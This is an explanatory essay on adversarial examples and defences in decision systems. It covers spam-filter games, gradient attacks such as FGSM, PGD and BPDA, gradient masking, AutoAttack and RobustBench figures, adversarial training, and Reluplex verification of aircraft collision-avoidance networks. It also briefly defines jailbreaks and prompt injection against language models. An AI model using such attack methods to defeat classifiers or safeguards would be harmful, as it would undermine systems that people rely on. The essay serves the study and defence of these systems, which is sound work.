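# Testing, adversarial training, white-box audit and robust design as responses to adversarial vulnerability in decision systems

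## Adversarial vulnerability and the four responses to it

A decision system is software that turns an input into a classification, a score, a move or an action with consequences. Examples include credit scorers, malware detectors, programs that play Go, and AI agents that read email and act on it. Developers usually judge such a system by how often it decides correctly on ordinary inputs. A system that does well by this measure can still fail on inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make it fail. These inputs are called adversarial examples, and a system is adversarially vulnerable if an attacker can find and use them.

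There are four main responses. What-if testing means altering inputs, by search or by hand, to find changes that flip the decision before an attacker does. Inoculation, usually called adversarial training, means generating adversarial examples and training the system to handle them correctly. It is separate from inoculation prompting, a technique for language models. In a white-box audit, someone, usually not the developer, examines the system with access to its parameters, data and documents. Robust design means building the model, or the software and procedures around it, so that a stated class of attacks cannot succeed.

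Few defences in use come with a proof. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe many advances in defence as empirical, meaning that developers adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack technique may defeat it.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Much of the early research concerned spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows the filter and incurs a penalty for each change to a message. The filter was naive Bayes, then the standard choice, which in effect adds up a weight for each word based on how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer could only add words, at most 20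 per message. The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer added words.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that takes the spammer into account. For each incoming message, it estimates the probability that a spammer trying to keep costs down produced it by disguising more obvious spam. That filter missed 93 of the 481, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed with no attacker present. But the researchers gave it the spammer's exact costs and method, which no real filter has. When the spammer could swap words for synonyms instead of adding them, the new filter missed 164, against 408 for the ordinary filter. When the researchers ran the word-adding game for many rounds, it never reached a stable state. Innocent-looking words stopped helping the spammer once spam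 was full of them, so the spammer dropped them, and then they looked innocent again.

The spammer in this game had the same information as the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who must first learn about the classifier he wants to fool.

Neural networks entered the subject about a decade later, through work with a different aim. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recount that the team wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. The network classified every photograph in one set altered this way as "ostrich".

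Changes designed to fool a network do far more damage than random noise. On scans of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06 in size. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The damaging inputs, which the team named adversarial examples, seem to sit in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits. Depending on the pair of models, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one also fooled the other. Biggio and Roli, whose group had independently attacked digit classifiers at about the same time, complain that later authors dated the field from this work and rediscovered much that spam and malware researchers already knew.

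Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can have large effects. Such a model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n features by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n. This total grows with n even if ε stays the same. An image has thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see in any one pixel may add up to a large change in the score.

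Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks were close enough to linear for the same thing to happen there, and used the idea to derive a fast attack. It computes how the network's error responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On the handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. After training on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. A control network trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2%, so the benefit came from choosing the changes adversarially. The adversarially trained network was still confident in its mistakes, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the altered images it misclassified.

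The arithmetic is beyond dispute for linear models, but it is much less clear whether it explains deep networks. The explanation requires a network to behave like a single linear function near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) instead reports many separate linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version, with more of them along the direction of the quick attack than along random directions. The inventors' explanation of why the attack works may therefore be wrong.

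### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A claim that a system is robust means little without a threat model, a description of the attacker that Biggio and Roli break down into goal, knowledge and means. A spammer may want to get his own messages through, or to make the filter useless by causing it to block legitimate mail. A malware author can add code to a malicious program but has to keep it working, which rules out many changes that would fool a detector.

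Attackers differ in how much they know about a system. White-box attackers have access to the model's internals, while black-box attackers have access only to its inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that white-box access is a strong assumption, which testers make mainly to learn how bad things could get, and that the black-box attacker is the more practical one. Biggio and Roli note that an attacker nearly always knows what task the system performs and roughly what data it learned from. A black-box attacker can therefore partly make up for the limited access by training a substitute model on similar data, attacking it with full access, and trying the results on the real target.

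An attack can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs prepared without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker starts from knowledge of the defence and changes the attack until it succeeds or the attacker gives up. Biggio and Roli illustrate the difference with a detector of malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov tested in 2013. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the detector's nonlinear form made it hard to attack, but their strategy was suited to linear detectors. Biggio's group wrote an attack that follows the gradient of the classification function, i.e. the direction in which the score changes fastest, and it evaded nonlinear classifiers too. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that PDF detectors of this type were vulnerable, so the 0.025% success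 rate had reflected the weakness of their earlier attack.

Definitions of an adversarial example differ on how small the change to the input must be. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) follows the usual practice in image research and defines one as a natural input with a small change. Biggio and Roli call the insistence on minimal changes a misconception, at least where security is at stake. A spammer has no reason to stop at the smallest edit that works if a larger one works more reliably. The wider definition, which also allows larger changes, is more useful for decision systems generally, where an attacker may do whatever the threat model allows.

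Clean accuracy is the share of correct decisions on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under the strongest attack tried. Studies of attacks often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Biggio and Roli prefer to plot accuracy against attack strength, because a system with better clean accuracy may be less accurate than another once the attack gets stronger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of this research, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) recommend using adaptive attacks and reporting both accuracies under equal attack budgets.

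Language models are open to two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to do what its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's intention. Tekeste and colleagues observe that these attacks work through the content of the text and the model's use of tools, and that a limit on the size of the change to the input hardly describes them. This makes it difficult to list in advance everything an attacker might do.

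### The worst case in symbols

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Let f be the decision function, x an input and y the correct decision for x. Let S(x) be the set of inputs into which the attacker can turn x, with x itself among them. Let L be a loss, a number that measures how bad a decision is; in the simplest case it is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. The worst case for x is then

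W(x) = max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ in S(x).

The formula assumes that y stays the same whatever the attacker does. This is obvious for a barely altered photograph. For a loan applicant, it depends on the change. Misstating a debt does not change the right decision, but paying off the debt may well change it.

Testing gives a lower bound on W(x), because every x′ that a tester tries gives a loss no larger than W(x). One flipped decision proves that the system is vulnerable at x, but the system may still be vulnerable there after a thousand failed attempts. Mądry and colleagues likewise write that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the most damaging input. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

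Inoculation sets the parameters of f so that W(x) is small on average over the training data, in practice by repeatedly attacking the current model and correcting it. The training attack, like a test, may miss the worst x′, and a small loss on the training data may not carry over to new inputs. An audit examines f and S with access to the internals. People tend to forget S, which often depends on office procedures that can't be discovered by inspecting the parameters. Design restricts f or S so that W(x) stays within a bound. Where the bound can be proved for a given decision, the result is a certificate, a proof that no change within the stated set can alter that decision.

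### One loan application, four responses

An invented lender scores applicants on three features, each on a scale of its own choosing, and approves an application if

2·income + 1·tenure − 3·debt ≥ 0,

where tenure is the time the applicant has spent in her present job. One applicant has true values of 0.5 for income, 0.1 for tenure and 0.5 for debt. Her score is 1.0 + 0.1 − 1.5 = −0.4, and the lender should refuse her. Income and debt are manipulable features, which means that the person who is up for judgment can change or misreport them. The threat model says that she can misstate each by up to 0.1.

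| What she misstates | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.4 | Refusal |
| Income only, 0.1 too high | −0.2 | Refusal |
| Debt only, 0.1 too low | −0.1 | Refusal |
| Both | +0.1 | Approval |

A tester who varies one feature at a time sees two refusals and passes the rule, measuring a worst-case loss of 0 when the true one is 1. Trying both features together is easy here, but random testing becomes much less effective as the number of features grows. If the tester moves each feature up or down at random, the damaging combination comes up on average once in four tries with two features and about once in a million with twenty. A search that follows the weights, or the gradient in a more complicated model, finds that combination directly.

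An auditor who reads the weights needs no test applications. Misstatements of 0.1 in income and debt can shift the score by 0.1·2 + 0.1·3 = 0.5, by the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues use, applied here to the two features open to misstatement. Any applicant whose true score lies between −0.5 and 0 can therefore obtain a loan she should not get. The auditor must also find out from the lender's documents or staff whether the lender checks the figures. If the rule were a large neural network instead of three weights, access to its internals would still allow a much better search, but nobody could work out the maximum shift just by reading the weights. The audit also does not change the rule, which stays the same until somebody acts on the finding.

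To protect the rule against misstatement, the lender adds misstated versions of past applications to its data, labels each with the decision that the true figures called for, and fits the rule again. The weights may stay the same while the bar rises from 0 to 0.5. The applicant with her doctored score of 0.1 now fails, as does everybody else whose true score is below 0 and who misstates by no more than 0.1. An honest applicant who scores 0.3 also fails, but she would have reached 0.8 and got the loan if she had misstated her figures too. The new bar therefore puts customers the lender would like to have at a disadvantage if they are honest. It also protects only against misstatements no larger than those in the training examples. If the first applicant misstates both figures by 0.2, she gains 1.0, reaches 0.6 and passes.

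Raising the bar is the crudest change that fitting the model could make. Fitting could instead shift weight away from income and debt. Early spam researchers did something similar, by Biggio and Roli's account, when they spread the weights more evenly over words so that a spammer had to change more of them. Shifting the weight this way would make the lender rely less on income and debt, presumably its most informative features. Some loss of this sort is common outside the example. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists the trade-off with clean accuracy among the method's standing problems, along with fairness and computing time.

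A lender who prefers robust design keeps the formula and verifies income and debt, for example with payslips and a credit register. That removes both from S(x). Tenure, which the first threat model treated as fixed, may also be open to misstatement, but its weight is 1, so an error of 0.1 moves the score by only 0.1. The applicant then reaches −0.3 and the lender refuses her. Only people whose true score is within 0.1 of the bar can still cross it. A bar of 0.1 would stop them too, and would turn away far fewer honest applicants than a bar of 0.5. The checks cost money and take time on every application, including the honest ones. If forged payslips get past the staff, income can be misstated again and the possible shift rises to 0.3.

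## Image classifiers: defences that failed later tests, and adversarial training

Image classification has the longest record of published defences that other researchers later retested. Much of that record concerns CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs that a classifier must sort into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. In the usual threat model, the attacker has white-box access and may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (written as 8/255), or about 3% of the range. This limit is easy to state and lets researchers compare very different defences, though few real attackers would have reason to respect it.

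By this measure, an ordinary network has no robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists one for comparison that correctly classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test photographs but none under attack.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, also known as the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss, ∇L(x), only once and uses only its signs:

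x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x)).

This is the best possible move if the loss is linear over the permitted range, but if the loss curves, a direction that works well at the original photograph may work poorly further from it.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It starts from a random point within the permitted range. At each step it moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. This return is the projection, written Π:

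x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α·sign(∇L(x(t)))).

(The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

Suppose a colour value is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, and α is 2. If the random start is 125, two upward steps take the value to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. By then the other values have also changed, so the gradient for this one may have changed sign. If it has, the next step lowers the value to 126. The one-step attack would have gone straight to 112 or 128 and stopped.

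Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks, then tested it with attacks of different strengths. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. When they computed the altered photographs on an ordinary copy of the network instead, the resistant network still classified 86.0% correctly. With the same limit on changes to the photographs, its reported robustness could therefore have been 46% or 86%, depending on the attack.

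They also checked whether PGD was missing inputs that caused much higher loss. For each of five test images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well for networks trained by their method, as years of stronger attacks have lowered the original figure by less than two points. It does not cover networks whose gradients are of little use to an attacker.

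### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a hypothetical defence might round each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing it to the network. A tiny change to a value usually disappears in the rounding, so the computed gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the defence would pass a test with PGD. But an attacker who raises a value from 119 to 121 changes the network's input from 112 to 128, so the rounding may even make the system easier to fool.

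An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by running the photograph through the whole system but computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, generalised this into the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of any step that has no useful slope. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, whose designers had all claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models the designers had chosen. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

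Some symptoms of masking are visible in a defence's own published figures. Results are suspicious if a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, because an attacker with more steps or more information should never do worse. They are also suspicious if accuracy stays high when the attacker may change almost anything. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that tested only with a one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 to pixels that run from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

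By 2020, many defenders were attacking their own defences adaptively before publication. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. They had to analyse each defence separately, as no single new attack worked on all thirteen. The original evaluations had typically used an attack that was too complicated or that optimised the wrong quantity. One of the defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The output therefore jumps whenever the set of winners changes, and the slope at a point reveals little about the output a short distance away. Averaging over many nearby points gives a usable slope again. For one version of this defence, RobustBench lists 18.50% robust accuracy under its standard test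 and 7.40% under a more persistent attack, with a note that an adaptive evaluation of another version left 0.16%.

These two studies don't give a failure rate for defences in general, since Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen as instructive cases. But the defences had passed peer review, and in most cases their authors had tried to break them. Researchers who have tried several attacks on their own defence without success have a reason to stop testing and publish. Defences for language models have since failed later tests in the same way.

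### A fixed set of attacks

RobustBench argues in its FAQ that adaptive evaluations, though good, cannot be standardised because tailoring an attack takes an expert's time. Croce and Hein (2020) offered a substitute called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on every photograph and counts the classifier as correct only if all four fail. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the attacks as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a preprint from September 2026, still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

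APGD is a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when the loss stops improving, and resumes from the best point found so far. APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, the loss most networks are trained with. When a network's output scores are very large, the gradient of the cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. APGD-DLR therefore uses a ratio of differences between output scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. Square uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. It alters square patches of the image at random and keeps each alteration that raises the loss.

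The attacks' settings are fixed because a defender who picks the step size and number of steps may pick badly, and results from papers that made different choices can't be compared. Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

For each model, RobustBench records clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, the architecture, and whether the training used extra data. It also flags results where AutoAttack may be unreliable. It excludes models that make random decisions, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation before each decision, because a fixed set of attacks can't test them reliably.

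Even with these restrictions, AutoAttack can overestimate how robust a defence is. Three entries on the CIFAR-10 list add a component to a network already trained to be robust, and the list also includes each network without the added component. One component, MeanSparse, suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. Another, the neural ODE block, is a layer meant to pull altered inputs back towards stable points.

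| Network and added component | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-94-16, MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, all three components seem to help, by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under the strongest known attack, all three modified networks do slightly worse than the originals. The attack on MeanSparse used BPDA, and the attack on the neural ODE block included altered images computed on the original network. These results show no sign of a gain, but they don't establish that the components do harm, because the originals may not have been attacked as thoroughly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only AutoAttack and therefore ranks MeanSparse as the most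 robust model on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

AutoAttack's fixed settings have other drawbacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case, and that a tester with more computing time cannot use it to get a better result. They select sets of attacks from a larger pool to fit the computing time available. When the limit on changes applied to each pixel value separately, as in the 8/255 rule, these sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to ten of the thirteen defended models held out for the comparison, and AutoAttack did better on the others.

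Researchers still propose defences that mask gradients, though some now acknowledge this. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces a network's final layer with one that assigns an image to the class whose typical features are nearest, and computes those typical features partly from the network's own predictions. Wang warns that this makes the output change abruptly and that an ordinary gradient attack would give a false sense of security. Wang therefore makes attack images using stand-in models with usable gradients, including the original network, and reports that the new layer still improves several of the best adversarially trained models. The test is sensible, because attack images made from an original network also defeated the neural ODE block. But the defence's inventor ran it, as inventors ran most of the tests whose results were later overturned.

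Only a certificate could guarantee a lower bound on these figures. The one CIFAR-10 entry that RobustBench marks as provably robust has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

### Training on the worst inputs found

Adversarial training survived the re-tests of 2018, and nearly all the leading entries on the list use it. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a formula, with θ for the network's parameters:

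min over θ of the average of [max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ in S(x)].

The two parts of this formula correspond to two nested loops. The inner loop attacks the current network by running PGD on each photograph in a small batch and keeping the final altered version. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 within the limit of 8. The outer loop then makes one ordinary training step on the altered photographs with their original labels, adjusting θ to reduce the loss. For the next batch, the inner loop attacks the slightly changed network.

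This may not reduce the worst-case loss, because once θ changes, a different x′ may become the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that the step is in a direction that reduces this loss if the inner loop has found the true maximum and the functions involved are smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss under attack kept falling during training.

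Adversarial training also requires a big enough network. Some small networks trained against PGD put every image in the same class, although the same networks learned to classify well in ordinary training. A boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood of each photograph on the right side is more complicated than one that separates only the photographs themselves.

The inner loop accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training because each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that, with the usual 10 steps, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

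Replacing PGD with the one-step attack would save most of this, but it can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues found that when large changes were permitted, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Zhao and colleagues list this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, among the main open problems of the method. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a recent example on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. At moderate sizes of change, a one-step method came within about a point of 10-step training. At the largest size it dropped to 0%, while 10-step training kept 4.13% and a one-step method with a safeguard against the collapse kept 3.46%. Fast training can work at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where one method on RobustBench reaches 43.21%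 with a fairly small network, close to the 44.04% listed for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

### CIFAR-10 from 2017 to 2026

The figures below are from the RobustBench list as of April 2026 and show robust accuracy under the best known attack. Only the last two rows are still current.

| Year | Main change in method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
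| 2019 | TRADES, a different training loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better ways of varying the training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a better use of computing time | 93.68% | 73.71% |

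The TRADES loss combines errors on unaltered images with a measure of how far an attack can move the network's output, and the developer sets the weight between them. Many later models use TRADES. *Auto-ART* mentions a later finding that it masks gradients under some settings, so it needs checking, as other methods do.

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first three years and by 8 in the next four. The top of the RobustBench list has not changed since 2024, and Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on it dated from that year. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, and the list alone doesn't show which.

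The list contains one nearly controlled comparison for judging how much of the rise came from better architectures and how much from better training. WideResNet-70-16 is a standard design with 70 layers, 16 times as wide as the basic version, and RaWideResNet-70-16 is a redesign of it for robustness. Both learned from 50 million synthetic images. The redesigned network reaches 71.07% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy, compared with 70.69% and 93.25% for the standard one. The difference in robust accuracy is 38 of the 10,000 test images, and another training run might well change it.

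Changes in training made a much bigger difference, raising the score of the same standard network, WideResNet-70-16, by more than 13 points with no change to its design. It scored 57.14% in 2020 with no extra data. In 2021 it reached 64.20% with a million synthetic images and 66.10% with 100 million. In 2023 it reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images from a better generator.

Larger networks also did better. The 2021 method with 100 million synthetic images gave 58.50% on a small network, 63.38% on a medium one and 66.10% on WideResNet-70-16. So a developer with a fixed budget should probably spend it on data and size before redesigning the network. But all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks on small photographs, and other designs might respond differently.

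### What more computing power would buy

To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic images of seven levels of quality. They then fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic images, it reads

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to be estimated. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E remains however large both become. Worse images raise both B and E. The formula predicted the losses well for two image generators that had played no part in the fitting.

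It also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, compared with the earlier 70.69%. Using more computation gave 73.71%, which is still the highest result on the list.

The outlook for further scaling was poor. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. The best network had used a little over 10^21, so the estimate extends the curve by almost nine powers of ten and the exact figure is unreliable. The researchers think more efficient training methods could shift the curve. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, more computing power alone will not solve the problem soon.

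To explain the 90% ceiling, the team examined the altered photographs that their best network had misclassified under AutoAttack, 2,629 out of 10,000. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify these, and the humans were right on average about 64% of the time. If the humans had classified all the other photographs correctly, their accuracy over the whole set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. By the team's criteria, 727 of the altered photographs no longer matched their labels. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the 727, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had, for instance, turned a horse into what looked like another animal.

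On pictures this small, an attacker working against a robust network can alter the correct decision y with a change of 8/255, although the formula for W(x) treats y as fixed. A score of 100% is then neither possible nor desirable. Removing the 727 photographs raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for humans to 96.46%. Three judges from the research team are too few for an exact figure, and none of the photographs had been designed to fool humans. Still, even if all 727 are invalid, they account for a little over a quarter of the network's errors, and people could mostly recognise the other 1,902 photographs it got wrong.

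### The trade-off with clean accuracy

Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a constructed problem. Each input has one strong feature, which points to the right class with probability p, and many weak ones, each only slightly informative. A classifier that adds up all the weak features is almost always right, but an attacker can push each one a little past zero so that together they point to the wrong class. They proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% leaves at most 19% robust accuracy. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features, so it is wrong 5% of the time. A lender that shifts weight away from income and debt faces a similar trade-off.

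Real photographs may not behave like this, so the loss of accuracy in practice has to be measured. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Much of this gap comes from older or weaker designs. For the 41 models where Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, the average gap was 7.9 points. It was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large set of bigger photographs, where the attacker may change each value by only 4/255. These comparisons are rough because the ordinary figures come from published papers that used different training methods.

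The averages also include many early models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, and clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together over the years. The leading model on RobustBench is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network listed for comparison, though it was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images that the ordinary network's training did not include. More and better data evidently reduce the loss of clean accuracy, at least where generators can supply them.

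Developers can also choose how to balance clean and robust accuracy. The entry MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the robust WideResNet-70-16 alone. For a system that rarely faces attackers, gaining about two points of clean accuracy may justify losing about one point of robust accuracy.

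### Changes that the training did not cover

Adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255 prepares a network only for changes within that limit. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with changes smaller than the training limit, robust accuracy was the same or better. With larger changes it fell, and for their handwritten-digit network, trained with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it fell sharply just beyond 0.3.

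They also tested changes measured by the ℓ2 norm. The 8/255 rule limits the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm). The ℓ2 norm measures the total length of the change, as one measures distance in space, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot if he leaves the others alone. Their tests suggested that the digit network resisted even large ℓ2 changes well, but Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, applied a wider range of attacks and found the same network highly vulnerable to them. Against an attacker who alters only a few pixels, by any amount, it did worse than networks with no defence. They also found it not much better than a simple method that first turns every pixel fully black or white. That method removes small changes to digits, which are nearly black and white anyway, but would be of little use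 on colour photographs.

Current benchmarks would not reveal such a weakness. Scionis and colleagues point out that none of them covers attacks on a few pixels, and that a model's rank can depend on the size of change the benchmark tests. When they varied the size under the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, under the ℓ∞ norm, all ten models moved by at least two places. A developer who expects changes of a different kind, or of a size other than 8/255, therefore has to test the candidate models against those changes instead of relying on the ranking.

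## Networks with proofs: aircraft collision avoidance and randomised smoothing

Researchers obtain certificates for neural networks in two ways. They can analyse a finished network with a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a stated set changes the decision or finds an input that does. Or they can build the classifier so that proofs are easy to obtain, by training it for that purpose or by taking a vote over noisy copies of each input.

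### Neural networks that advise aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers originally stored its logic in a table that maps sensor measurements to advice. The table takes more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they experimented with replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these prototypes to test a new verifier.

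Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's position and heading as angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, which means keep going, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

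An earlier way of certifying collision avoidance systems was to run them through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for neural networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points. An unusual encounter could trigger such a fault even without an attacker.

### How a solver handles each unit's two cases

Each network has 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, in six layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (active) or zero if it is negative (inactive). With every unit fixed as active or inactive, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard methods could quickly find its worst input. But 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10^90.

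An invented network with two units shows how a solver can use the cases. The inputs are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. Unit A outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) and unit B outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂). The decision is positive if the score A − B − 0.5 is above zero. Here A is 0.9, B is 0.1 and the score is 0.3. An attacker may shift each input by up to 0.1.

Unit A is active whatever the attacker does, because x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.7. Unit B could be in either case, because x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, so the solver splits the problem in two:

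- If B is active, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is at least 0.3, the score is at least 0.1.
- If B is inactive, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Neither input can then be below 0.4, so the score is at least 0.3.

The score is positive in both cases, so no permitted change can flip the decision.

Reluplex is designed to split as rarely as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the value its input should produce while it searches for a solution. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs of that unit. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, which often settles their cases. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

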